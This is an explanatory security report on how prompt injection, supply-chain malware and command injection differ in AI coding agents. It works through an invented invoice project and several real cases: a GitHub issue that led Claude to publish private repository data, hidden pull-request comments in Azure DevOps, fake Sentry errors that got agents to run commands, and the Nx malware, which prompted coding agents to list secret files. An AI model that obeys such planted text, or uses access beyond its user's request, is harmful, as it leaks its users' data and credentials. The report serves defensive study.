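# Prompt injection, supply-chain malware and command injection in coding agents: how they differ and what they share

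## What the three kinds of attack are

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code for a developer, usually with that developer's permissions on the machine. Attackers can turn such a program against the person running it in at least three ways, which people who write about security often call prompt injection. In prompt injection proper, the model reads an attacker's text and acts on it as though it were an instruction from the developer. Supply-chain malware is malicious code inside software that the victim installs. Command injection is a flaw in an ordinary program that lets untrusted text become part of a command that the operating system runs. Any of the three can lead to the same stolen password, which is partly why people confuse them, but each needs a different fix, made by a different person.

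### How a coding agent builds its context

The language model inside a coding agent does one thing: given a stretch of text, it produces a continuation. It cannot open a file or run a test. The program around it does that, and Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, calls this program a harness. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, along with the format for requesting one. When the model's output contains a request, the harness picks it out, runs the tool, pastes the result into the prompt and queries the model again. Most coding agents offer a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful of these run whatever terminal command the model writes. Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI are the examples that Willison gives in *What is agentic engineering?*

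The model keeps nothing from one query to the next, so the harness has to send it the whole conversation every time. That text is the model's context, and in OpenAI's Codex it comes from several sources. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the context starts with a system message, the tool definitions, and a set of instructions that comes either with the agent or from the user's configuration. Codex then adds a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files a command may touch and whether it may use the network), guidance gathered from several places, a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request. InfoQ (2026), summarising Bolin's post, lists AGENTS.md among the inputs. AGENTS.md is an agent instruction file, which a project keeps beside its code to guide agents. So the context may already hold text by OpenAI, the developer and whoever wrote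 the repository before the developer has asked for anything.

Suppose a developer maintains a small open-source program for printing invoices. A stranger reports a crash on the project's public issue page, and the developer asks the agent to fix the bug. The model requests the bug report, then a source file, then a test run, and the harness appends each result to the context. By the time the model proposes a change, the developer's one-sentence request is in the same text as several thousand words from elsewhere. Codex begins each new prompt with the old one, unchanged, because this saves computation. A paragraph the agent fetched in its second step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless Codex has condensed the conversation because it was getting too long.

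Codex labels the items in its starting prompt with roles, in a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The labels influence how much weight the model gives to an item, but current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

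### How MCP connects an agent to outside tools

Many of an agent's tools come from other people's programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect a language model application to outside tools and data (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). When the current version came out in July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

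Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a client, which is the agent's side of the connection, and a server, which is the program that offers the tools. An agent opens one client for each server it uses. Some servers run on the developer's machine, for instance to give access to local files, while others run on a company's computers, like the one for the error-tracking service Sentry.

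The client first requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema for its arguments. The agent combines the tools from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model selects a tool, it writes the arguments and the client sends them to the server. The server runs the tool and returns a result, often plain text, which the client passes to the model. For the invoice program, a server might offer a tool that converts an invoice file to text. The model would supply the file name and receive the text.

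Whoever writes a server also writes its tool descriptions, and the model has little else to go on when it chooses a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on how the tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also requires servers to validate all inputs and sanitize their outputs. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any tool call. These measures work only if the people who write clients and servers implement them, and a server can change its list of tools later. The agent's own protections may not cover MCP tools either. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from MCP servers have to supply their own safeguards.

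The direction in which text moves affects what an attacker can target. Tool descriptions and results carry text from the server into the model's context, where it may influence the model. Arguments carry text from the context into the server's code, which may handle it unsafely if the programmer was careless.

### Prompt injection in the strict sense

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, just after Riley Goodside showed that a text could stop GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, from translating it. Goodside's prompt asked for a French translation, but the text to be translated told the model to ignore those instructions and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain trick instructions.

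Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining a user's words to a prompt they had written in advance. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and called it prompt injection, after SQL injection. SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database query because the programmer built the query by joining strings together.

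People soon used the name "prompt injection" for other things, and Willison (2024) complained about this in March 2024. His definition, which appears in full in the series of posts that Willison (2025) collects as *Prompt injection*, is a class of attacks that target applications built on language models by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. He adds that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". David C gives much the same definition but emphasizes the developer's mistake of joining the two and then treating the model's response as if a robust boundary separated them.

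In a coding agent, the trusted input is the system prompt and the developer's request. The untrusted input is anything an outsider could have written, such as a bug report, a web page or the output of somebody else's tool. Files in the repository can be either. An AGENTS.md that the developer wrote is trusted and one in a stranger's repository is not, although the harness may load both the same way.

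Jailbreaking does not meet Willison's test for prompt injection. It means getting a model to do what its training or rules forbid, whether or not any untrusted text has entered a trusted prompt. In one of Willison's examples, a user asks a chatbot to imitate a grandmother who used to read out napalm recipes. The user is the attacker, the obstacle is the model's own training, and no outsider's text has been added to someone else's instructions. In a contrasting example, an email asks someone's digital assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Forwarding email is the assistant's job, so the request breaks no rule that a safety filter would enforce. A product that claims to stop prompt injection, but whose makers trained it on jailbreaks, might block the grandmother request and let the email through.

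Prompt injection and jailbreaking sometimes overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in a system prompt, so a user who overrides those rules has done both at once. A jailbreaking technique can also make a model follow an injected instruction it would otherwise refuse. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat the two as separate steps of one attack, in which injection gets the text into the context and jailbreaking removes the model's refusal if there is one. They note that injection may be enough when the text asks for something the model would ordinarily do. Coding agents routinely read files and run commands, so often there is no refusal to remove.

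### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instructions into the application. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* gives the example of a website that recommends books. The developer prompts the model to recommend a book for the person described, but instead of a description, the visitor enters an instruction to ignore the prompt and write a threat. This form matters less for a coding agent on a developer's own machine, because the person typing already has all the access the agent has.

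Indirect prompt injection is the dangerous kind for coding agents. The attacker plants instructions in content that the application reads for someone else, and that user becomes the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea and the name in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat assistant, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. They noted that an attacker can leave the text on a web page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or trick the user into copying and pasting it. A short instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else. For code completion, the attacker could put the text in a public repository whose code other people import. They compared having a model process untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

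In early 2023, the worst a code-completion tool could do was suggest bad code that a programmer might accept. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, write that assistants gained access to the file system, the shell and the web from 2024 onward. With that access, injecting a prompt is now close to literally running code. Brodt and colleagues observe that one poisoned page can also reach every user whose application retrieves it.

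Indirect prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In 2024 someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it about the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a witty gerbil because the release notes contained a sample prompt about pretending to be one. The search step had pulled that passage into the context, and the model followed the prompt. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection.

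In a deliberate prompt injection against the invoice project, the stranger might describe the crash accurately in the bug report, then add a paragraph addressed to any AI system working on the problem. The stranger claims there that a proper diagnosis needs the contents of the developer's credentials file and asks for them in a reply on the public page. The agent fetches the report, the harness pastes it into the context, and the model reads the file and posts the reply, with every tool working as its author intended.

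### The wider usage

Many people use "prompt injection" for any input that makes a model do something it should not. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison explains that people guess at the meaning of a new term, and those who have never met SQL injection guess that this one means putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, also used the term broadly, to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, with jailbreaking as a subset. Schulhoff had found no clear, agreed definitions when writing the competition's paper. An online discussion that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed Schulhoff's mind, and Schulhoff wrote the Learn Prompting article to retract the broad definition.

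According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two well-known catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, also class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security grants that this has some logic, because in both cases somebody manipulates a model's behaviour through crafted input. That is the best reason for using the term in its wide sense, and a fairly good one for people who train models, since the two attacks look alike to them and the same adversarial training may help against both. Willison's test can also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because nearly every deployed model has a system prompt, so almost anything a user types ends up next to trusted text.

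The strict sense is more useful for a coding agent because it depends on the application's design. An engineer can apply it before any attack has happened, by tracing who can write into the context and what the agent can do afterwards. The wide sense gives no such starting point, and it tends to keep expanding. Brodt and colleagues call the term a "catch-all label" for attacks on language model applications. Maloyan and Namiot's taxonomy of prompt injection includes both tool squatting, where an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close to that of a real one, and the interception of network traffic. Interception can reasonably be included as a means of delivery, because someone who controls the connection could rewrite a tool's result to carry instructions. But a squatted tool that steals data when the agent calls it need not contain any instruction to the model, so even the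 wide definition does not obviously cover it. This report uses "prompt injection" in the strict sense from here on.

### Supply-chain malware and command injection

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or software components that they choose to install or update. Malicious code that arrives this way is called supply-chain malware. Modern programs depend on dozens or hundreds of packages written by other people, which a program called a package manager downloads from a public registry. Some package managers also run a script from the package during installation, so malicious code can run before anyone uses the package.

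In another version of the invoice project, the bug report is honest. The crash comes from an outdated library for handling dates, so the agent raises the version number and runs the package manager. A few days earlier, an attacker took over the library maintainer's account and published a new release. Its installation script copies the developer's credentials to the attacker's server. The harness adds a line to the context reporting that the installation succeeded, and the model runs the tests, which pass. Updating the library was the right fix, and no text misled the model about its task.

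Command injection happens in the shell, the program that turns a line of text into commands for the operating system. The shell gives certain characters a special meaning, and some of them end one command and start another. If a programmer builds a line by pasting in text from outside, whoever supplies that text can include those characters and add a command of their own. Willison lists command injection among the flaws that come from joining trusted instructions to untrusted input. Prompt injection has the same cause, so the shared word "injection" is partly justified. In Brodt and colleagues' comparison, the two differ in what executes the payload, which is a shell for command injection and a language model for prompt injection.

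This time the stranger attaches a sample invoice that triggers the crash. The report is accurate and the invoice is harmless, but the file's name contains characters that a shell treats as the start of a new command. The agent saves the file and calls the MCP tool that converts invoices to text, with the file's name as the argument. The server's code pastes the name into a command line and passes the line to a shell, which runs the conversion and then runs the rest of the name as a command. The server is vulnerable, meaning that it has a flaw an attacker can use, but it is not malicious, because the attacker neither wrote it nor runs it. The model made the call that the task needed. The fault is in the server, and the specification's rule about validating inputs is meant to prevent it.

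### Three questions for sorting a case

Real incidents do not fit these categories so neatly, but three questions help to classify them. The questions are a working test for the cases in the following sections, not an established standard.

| | What first interprets the attacker's payload? | Would the attack work with the model removed? | What repair would close the hole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (the bug report with a hidden request) | The model | No | No single patch; limits on what the agent can reach and do after reading strangers' text |
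| Supply-chain malware (the date library) | The program that installs or runs the package | Yes | Removal of the bad release, a return to a safe version, new credentials |
| Command injection (the file name) | A shell | Yes | A change to the server's code, so that the name never becomes part of a command line |

Here, to interpret text means to treat it as an instruction. Nearly everything in a coding agent passes through the model at some point, including the hostile file name, but the model only copied that name from its context into the tool's argument. The shell was the first component to treat it as an instruction. A prompt injection may well end in a shell too, if the injected text leads the model to run a command. But in that case the model has already misread the injected text as an instruction, and the shell receives a well-formed command from a program that has permission to issue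 it.

Removing the model means imagining a person doing the same job by hand, with the same tools. Someone who updates the date library loses the same credentials, and someone who converts the oddly named invoice triggers the same hidden command. Someone who reads the bug report finds a strange paragraph addressed to AI systems and hopefully ignores it. A trusting person might comply, but that would be fraud against the person, which is a different attack. Brodt and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define promptware as malware triggered by a prompt. They exclude traditional software exploits, even in applications that use a language model, because no prompt starts those attacks and they do not exploit the model. Even when an attack would work without the model, the agent still matters. It may install packages faster than a person would, and with nobody watching, so the same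 malware could reach more victims.

This question is also the easiest to test, because an investigator can call the converter directly with the suspicious file name. According to Brodt and colleagues, command injection is deterministic, unlike prompt injection. If a payload works on one run and fails on the next with nothing else changed, that suggests the attack works through the model.

The three attacks require different repairs. The server's author can fix the command injection in a few lines by passing the file name to the converter as a separate argument, without using a shell. After that, no file name can start a command. The registry, the maintainer and everyone who installed the bad release of the date library have to repair the damage from that attack, and changing the agent's prompt would not undo it. Prompt injection has no similarly simple fix because the model has no separate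 channel for data. David C advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks and not to count on a cure.

Different kinds of attack can have the same outcome and arrive by the same route, so neither is much use for telling them apart. Brodt and colleagues list remote code execution (an attacker's code running on the victim's machine) as a possible result of command injection, and also of prompt injection when the agent has shell tools. A stranger's bug report contained both the hidden request and the hostile file name, but only the request was prompt injection.

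When the answers suggest different kinds of attack, the case is usually a chain of attacks, and the questions apply to each one separately. For example, a prompt injection in a bug report can cause the model to write a malicious argument, which then causes a command injection when a server puts it into a shell command without escaping it. Fixing the server would block that route, but another bug report could still cause the model to do something else harmful.

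## Prompt injection alone: a public GitHub issue that exposed private repositories

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs filed an issue on a public GitHub repository, much as the stranger does in the invoice project. An AI agent read the issue and published the repository owner's salary. The researchers had set up the account and its repositories for the demonstration, but the agent, the model and the connection to GitHub were real products. Later summaries have altered the attacker's text, so the best source is the researchers' own post, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025).

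### From the issue to the pull request

The demonstration account had one public repository containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones containing personal projects and sensitive information about the owner. The owner used Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop chat program, running Claude 4 Opus and connected to GitHub's official MCP server. With GitHub's tools, the chat program can do much of a coding agent's work, such as reading bug reports and proposing changes to files.

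On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or a request, and anyone with an account can file one on a public repository. The researchers, playing the attacker, filed one on the Pacman game's repository. Willison transcribes it in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They praised the project and complained that too few people had heard of its author. To fix this, they proposed reading the README (the introductory file) of every repository the author has, adding a chapter about the author to the game's README, and listing the author's other projects there. They also claimed that the author doesn't care about privacy. They hid nothing and did not pretend to be the system or the developer. A person reading the issue would probably have found it odd and a bit pushy.

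The owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository. Claude went through them until it reached the attacker's text. It then read from the private repositories, added what it found to the game's README, and submitted the new version as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before the owner accepts it. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository as soon as it exists, so the information was public whether or not the owner accepted the change. The information included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the salary.

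Claude could reach the private repositories because they were covered by the owner's access token, a credential that lets a program act for a user. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, published by heise online, explains that the server works on the user's account and so gives the agent the user's private information. Invariant does not list the token's permissions, but Claude's actions imply that they included at least reading issues on the public repository, reading files in the private ones, and writing to the public one. A developer who wanted help with several projects might well grant all of these. Maloyan and Namiot add that once a token covers a repository, the server does not ask for confirmation for each file.

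But their version of the attacker's text differs from Invariant's. They show a comment that is invisible on the web page and asks for the files in the developer's SSH folder, which holds keys for logging in to other computers. Invariant's issue was in plain view and asked only for material on GitHub. GitHub's server connects an agent to GitHub, not to the developer's disk, so stealing SSH keys would have required another tool. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), which sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions, matches Invariant's account. It classifies the GitHub attack as visible, readable without decoding, and complete in a single piece of text.

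### Why this is prompt injection and nothing else

The model was the first component to treat the attacker's text as an instruction. GitHub stored the issue and the MCP server delivered it, but neither acted on its contents. A person reading the issues by hand would have had no reason to publish their own salary at a stranger's suggestion. The owner installed no malicious package, and no shell parsed the issue, since Claude's calls went to GitHub as ordinary read and write requests. GitHub wrote the MCP server, and its tools worked as intended. Invariant contrasts the attack with tool poisoning, where the attacker's instructions are in a tool's description.

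Each of Claude's steps was also a permitted use of a tool, since people connect agents to GitHub to read issues, open files and submit pull requests. An access check on any single step would have passed, because GitHub was checking the owner's permissions, which covered every step. The harm came from the order of the steps and from who had asked for them. Claude put private text in a public place at the request of someone with no right to see it. Invariant calls a harmful sequence like this a toxic agent flow.

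Invariant reports a successful run but no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible with a leading model of the time, but not how often it would have worked. The attack also depended on the owner's settings. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

### What a patch could do, and what a narrower token would change

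Invariant writes that the code of GitHub's server has no flaw and that GitHub cannot solve the problem with server-side patches alone. That description fits the facts better than the opening of the same post, which calls the case a critical vulnerability in the server, or OWASP's catalogue, which files it under supply chain.

GitHub could stop the server from returning text by strangers, but then the agent could no longer read a public project's bug reports, which is a large part of what it is for. GitHub could also filter out suspicious text, but issues are normally requests, and "add something about the author to the README" is an ordinary one. It became an attack because it was combined with private repositories, and the text alone does not show whether the owner would want that. Chang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a document that contains an instruction to send a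 finished report to a certain address. That sentence is just content if the user has asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They class the GitHub attack as "on-topic" because its demands fell within the workflow that the user had authorized, and such attacks are harder for a filter to separate from the real task.

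Willison calls the underlying problem a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. He had worried that people would combine these by connecting several MCP servers to one agent, but GitHub's server alone provided all three. He wrote that he did not know the best fix. Most practical fixes remove one of the three, because an agent that lacks any of them cannot leak private data in this way.

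A narrower token would have kept the agent out of the private repositories. One commenter in a forum thread titled *GitHub MCP exploited* noted that GitHub lets users create tokens that cover a single repository. With a token for the Pacman game alone, Claude would still have read the issue and might still have followed its instructions, but its requests for the private repositories would have failed. At worst, it would have opened a useless or perhaps harmful pull request, since the token would still have let it write to the game's repository. This is a large improvement for little work. It helps less when a task spans several repositories, or when a private repository itself contains text from outsiders, such as customers' error reports.

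Invariant finds fixed tokens too rigid and recommends a rule that the agent's surroundings enforce while it works. Its example allows one repository per session. A monitor compares the repository named in each tool call with those in earlier calls, and blocks the call if they differ. In the demonstration, Claude would have named the Pacman game first and could not have opened a private README afterwards. The rule does not depend on recognizing malicious text, which is its main attraction. But it would also block honest work across repositories, and the short version in the post compares only calls that name a repository. A call that lists all of a user's repositories would need separate treatment, and Willison considered the request for that list the key part of the attack. (Invariant sells the product that enforces the rule.)

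Human approval might have worked here too. An owner who asked about Pacman issues and then saw a request to open a private repository would have had a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong. But it is hard to stay that attentive over a few hundred requests. NVIDIA's AI Red Team warns in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that users get into the habit of approving risky actions without reviewing them.

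### Azure DevOps: a hidden comment and a missing safeguard

In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security published a demonstration attack that used invisible text of the kind Maloyan and Namiot describe. It targeted Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies keep code, documentation and build systems. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026), the attacker needs permission to contribute to one project, so a colleague or contractor is more likely to carry out the attack than a stranger.

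The attacker opens a normal-looking pull request and puts instructions in its description as an HTML comment. Azure DevOps doesn't display the comment, but its API returns the full description, which the MCP server passes to the agent. A reviewer then asks the agent to review the change. In Manifold's test, the agent started a pipeline (an automated build job) in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the attacker could not open, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. The attack worked on a local copy of version 2.7.0 with both agents Manifold tested, Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Manifold had set both to run tools without asking.

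The Hacker News calls this a confused-deputy bug. In such a bug, someone who lacks a program's privileges gets the program to use them on their behalf. The term fits the GitHub case equally well. Here the attacker gains access to whatever the reviewer can see and the attacker can't. Manifold considers this difference in access normal, since reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they review.

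Unlike GitHub's server, Microsoft's had an identifiable omission in its code. Microsoft had already added a safeguard called spotlighting, which wraps untrusted text in markers so that the model can tell it from instructions. The tools that return wiki pages and build logs applied it, but the tool that returns a pull request did not. Manifold told The Hacker News that the root cause is in the server's code. This is compatible with Invariant's conclusion about GitHub, because fixing the code would make the attack harder without ruling it out. Microsoft should add the missing markers, which would take only a few lines, but they are just more text in the model's context, and the model may still follow the instructions between them.

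Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" but did not say whether it would change the code. It pointed out that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person has to run an AI tool on the content. It advised customers to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them, but that advice is weak against this attack because the comment does not appear on the reviewer's screen. As of 21 July 2026, The Hacker News had found no fixed release, no CVE record (the standard entry for a vulnerability in a particular product) and no public report of anyone using the technique outside Manifold's tests. Manifold had not tested the Microsoft-hosted version of the server.

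### Agentjacking: fake errors in Sentry

A month before the Azure DevOps finding, Tenet Security published an attack in which planted text led to running code, whereas the GitHub and Azure DevOps demonstrations had only leaked documents. The attack went through Sentry, an error-tracking service. A website that uses Sentry must let visitors' browsers send crash reports, so it includes a credential called a DSN in the page's code. The DSN only permits sending, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. As Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) points out, anyone who looks at the page's source can therefore send Sentry a fake error.

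Tenet's fake error contained a section formatted like Sentry's own advice for fixing a problem, with a command to run. When a developer asked an agent to fix the errors in Sentry, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, mistook the command for part of the diagnosis and ran it with the developer's permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Tenet as saying that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether a real crash produced the error. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the command in the proof of concept downloaded a Tenet-controlled package from the public npm registry and ran it. An attacker's package could have collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

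Tenet used the package only to store the code that the injected instruction told the agent to run. The developer never chose the package and no project depended on it, so the attack only resembles supply-chain malware. It might also work without a model. Tenet argues that the fake advice is indistinguishable from Sentry's, and a hurried developer might have pasted the command into a terminal. That would be fraud against a person, and it would probably succeed less often, because a developer can wonder why a crash report recommends an unfamiliar package.

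Tenet found 2,388 organizations with an exposed DSN and saw more than 100 agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, act on errors it had planted. An attacker could plant an error at any of the 2,388 organizations, but some may not let an agent read Sentry. The agents' actions are better evidence of danger, because Tenet confirmed that they ran its code at real organizations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers.

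According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, the fake report contains Markdown injection, meaning that the attacker's text includes its own formatting marks. Sentry could remove these marks or block known wording, but a filter is unlikely to stop every rewording, and genuine error reports may also contain commands. Sentry also cannot easily require a secret from whoever sends an error, because visitors to a web page can see any secret in its code. Tenet describes the flaw as a limitation of the models, not a misconfiguration that someone could patch.

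In August, Tenet extended the attack to two other services under the name "Ghostjacking", which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Cloudflare's firewall copies blocked requests word for word into its log, so an attacker can plant instructions there by sending a request that the firewall is sure to block. An agent that reviewed the log then changed the company's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic, to point at the attacker. This worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code using Cloudflare's recommended setup. For Datadog, a monitoring service, Tenet found more than 2,700 public keys that would let an attacker plant a false alert. With Sentry, the researchers first got the service's own AI, Seer, to read the fake report and repeat the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, which the coding agent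 then trusted. Marking strangers' text as untrusted would have helped at that last step only if the mark had survived Seer's rewriting.

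## Supply-chain malware that used AI tools: the Nx packages

Nx is a build tool, a program that compiles and tests the parts of a large software project in the right order. Developers install it about six million times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions there, in an attack usually known as s1ngularity. The malware stole credentials from developers' machines. If it found a coding agent, it also started the agent and prompted it to list valuable files. The attacker got in through a shell, and the most damaging thefts didn't need a model, but people often discuss the attack alongside prompt injection because the malware prompted coding agents.

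### How a pull request title led to the publishing token

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces the maintainers' security advisory, which includes a timeline to the minute. Strumpflohner's postmortem on the Nx blog, *S1ngularity*, explains which settings made the theft possible.

On 21 August the team added a workflow, a job that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a repository. This one checked that pull request titles followed the project's format. It printed each title by pasting it into a line of shell script, the same mistake as in the invoice converter. This allowed command injection without a coding agent, because anyone who opened a pull request could run commands on GitHub's machine by putting them in the title.

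The workflow also used a trigger that runs jobs with the permissions of the project's own repository, even when an outsider's pull request starts them. Each run received a temporary GitHub token. GitHub had made these tokens read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new repositories, and tokens in the Nx repository still had write access.

Someone pointed out the flaw on X about six hours after the team merged the workflow. The next afternoon the team removed the workflow from the main branch and believed this fixed the flaw. But older branches still had the vulnerable copy, and with this trigger GitHub uses the copy on whichever branch the pull request targets. The team had also not seen how the flaw could expose a secret, since the workflow had no access to any. However, the temporary token could start a second workflow, which publishes Nx and had access to the npm publishing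 token.

On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request, apparently against one of those older branches. The commands in its title took the GitHub token and used it to run the publishing workflow with the attacker's script instead of the normal one. The script sent the npm token to a web address the attacker could read. The attacker then deleted the traces. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) attributes the compromise to a phishing attack on package maintainers in mid-September, but the Nx maintainers found the pull request and the workflow run in GitHub's audit logs from August.

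Two days later the attacker used the stolen token to publish directly to npm. The first bad version appeared at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time, and seven more followed within about two hours, along with bad versions of several related packages. A user reported the problem at 8:30, a member of the team noticed at 9:58, and npm removed the main package's bad versions at 10:44, a little over four hours after the first appeared. Two smaller packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, almost twelve hours. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, puts the exposure at five hours and twenty minutes, measured until the maintainers revoked the compromised access.

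### What the install script took

The malicious packages contained a script that npm runs automatically after installation. On Windows the script stopped immediately. On Linux and macOS it copied the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys, got the user's GitHub token from GitHub's command-line program, and read the npm settings file, which may hold another token. It also looked for three coding agents. It then used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded what it had collected there, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. It also added a shutdown command to the files that a terminal reads when it opens, perhaps just to cause trouble.

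Some victims had no project that used Nx. They had Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor that installed the latest version of Nx whenever it started, to check the version number, so opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware. The maintainers list other less obvious ways a package can get installed, including by AI agents.

Two security companies measured the damage from the leaked repositories. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts users and GitGuardian (2025) counts repositories, so their figures do not match exactly.

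| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: victims with leaked secrets | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories |
| First wave: different secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Second wave: private repositories made public | Over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts | 10,767 |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | About 50% | 33% |

These figures are minimum counts of infections, because the malware uploaded data only if GitHub's command-line program was installed and the malware could use it to create a repository. An unknown number of people ran the malware without leaking anything.

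The second wave began on 28 August, when an attacker used GitHub tokens from the first wave to make victims' private repositories public. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), GitHub had taken down the first leaked files after about eight hours, but almost 90% of the leaked tokens that Wiz checked still worked more than a day later. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in the newly public repositories, 11,168 of them valid. In a third wave, an attacker used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to one organization.

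### How often the agents complied

The three agents were Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. The script ran whichever it found, using an option that turns off permission requests, and passed it a prompt. Snyk believes this is probably one of the first documented cases of malware using AI assistants in this way.

The attacker tried at least three prompts in about two hours. The first described files whose names suggested cryptocurrency wallets, login keys or passwords. In the second, the attacker told the agent that it was an authorized penetration tester, someone hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. In the third, the attacker called it a file-search agent and asked for configuration files. In all three, the attacker asked only for a list of file locations, and the malware's script then read and uploaded the files.

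This usually failed. GitGuardian found 366 systems where the malware had targeted an AI tool, and the tool had written the list on only 95 of them. GitGuardian attributes much of the shortfall to refusals, and some agents said the request looked like credential theft. Wiz's breakdown suggests that refusals were only part of the cause. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and more often when the prompt mentioned penetration testing, so that cover story seems to have increased refusals. Gemini refused less, but in almost a quarter of its runs a default setting kept it inside the current project's folder. Other agents had run out of credit or had login problems. Many that did search looked only in Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

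Wiz's first report said the AI activity succeeded in "hundreds of cases", which is true if success means that some files leaked. Its later analysis found about 20,000 leaked files from 225 users, containing fewer than 100 different valid secrets, less than a twentieth of the roughly 2,000 Wiz counted in the first wave. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.

The script took the GitHub and npm tokens without any agent, and the second wave needed only the GitHub tokens. Kurmi also lists wallets among the data the malware collected, but the code he shows as evidence is the prompt. The attacker relied on the agents to find those files, although a few lines of ordinary code could have searched for the same file names. Wiz suggests that a prompt offers flexibility and may get past security software that looks for familiar malicious code. That is plausible, but relying on agents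 was a serious disadvantage in this attack because the search worked only if the agent was logged in and the model complied.

### Why the prompt was not an injection

Under Willison's definition, prompt injection needs a trusted prompt for the untrusted text to enter, such as the owner's request in the GitHub demonstration. The victims of the Nx malware had not asked their agents to do anything. A program already running under the developer's account started a new session and wrote the whole request. The agent was right to treat that text as an instruction, because it arrived where the user's instructions go, but it was mistaken about who was giving the instruction and could not reliably tell from the text.

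All three questions for sorting a case point to supply-chain malware. The program that npm started to run the install script was the first to act on the attacker's payload. The malware would still have stolen the tokens without the models. The fix was to delete the malicious versions and replace the stolen credentials, which required no change to any agent.

The Nx attack can still arguably be called prompt injection. The agent's system prompt was in the same session, so the attacker's text appeared beside trusted text. The attacker also took the user's place, as in direct injection. Brodt and colleagues describe the first stage of an attack as inserting malicious instructions into an application's context, which fits the Nx prompt. The model also affected the result, since refusals protected some people's files.

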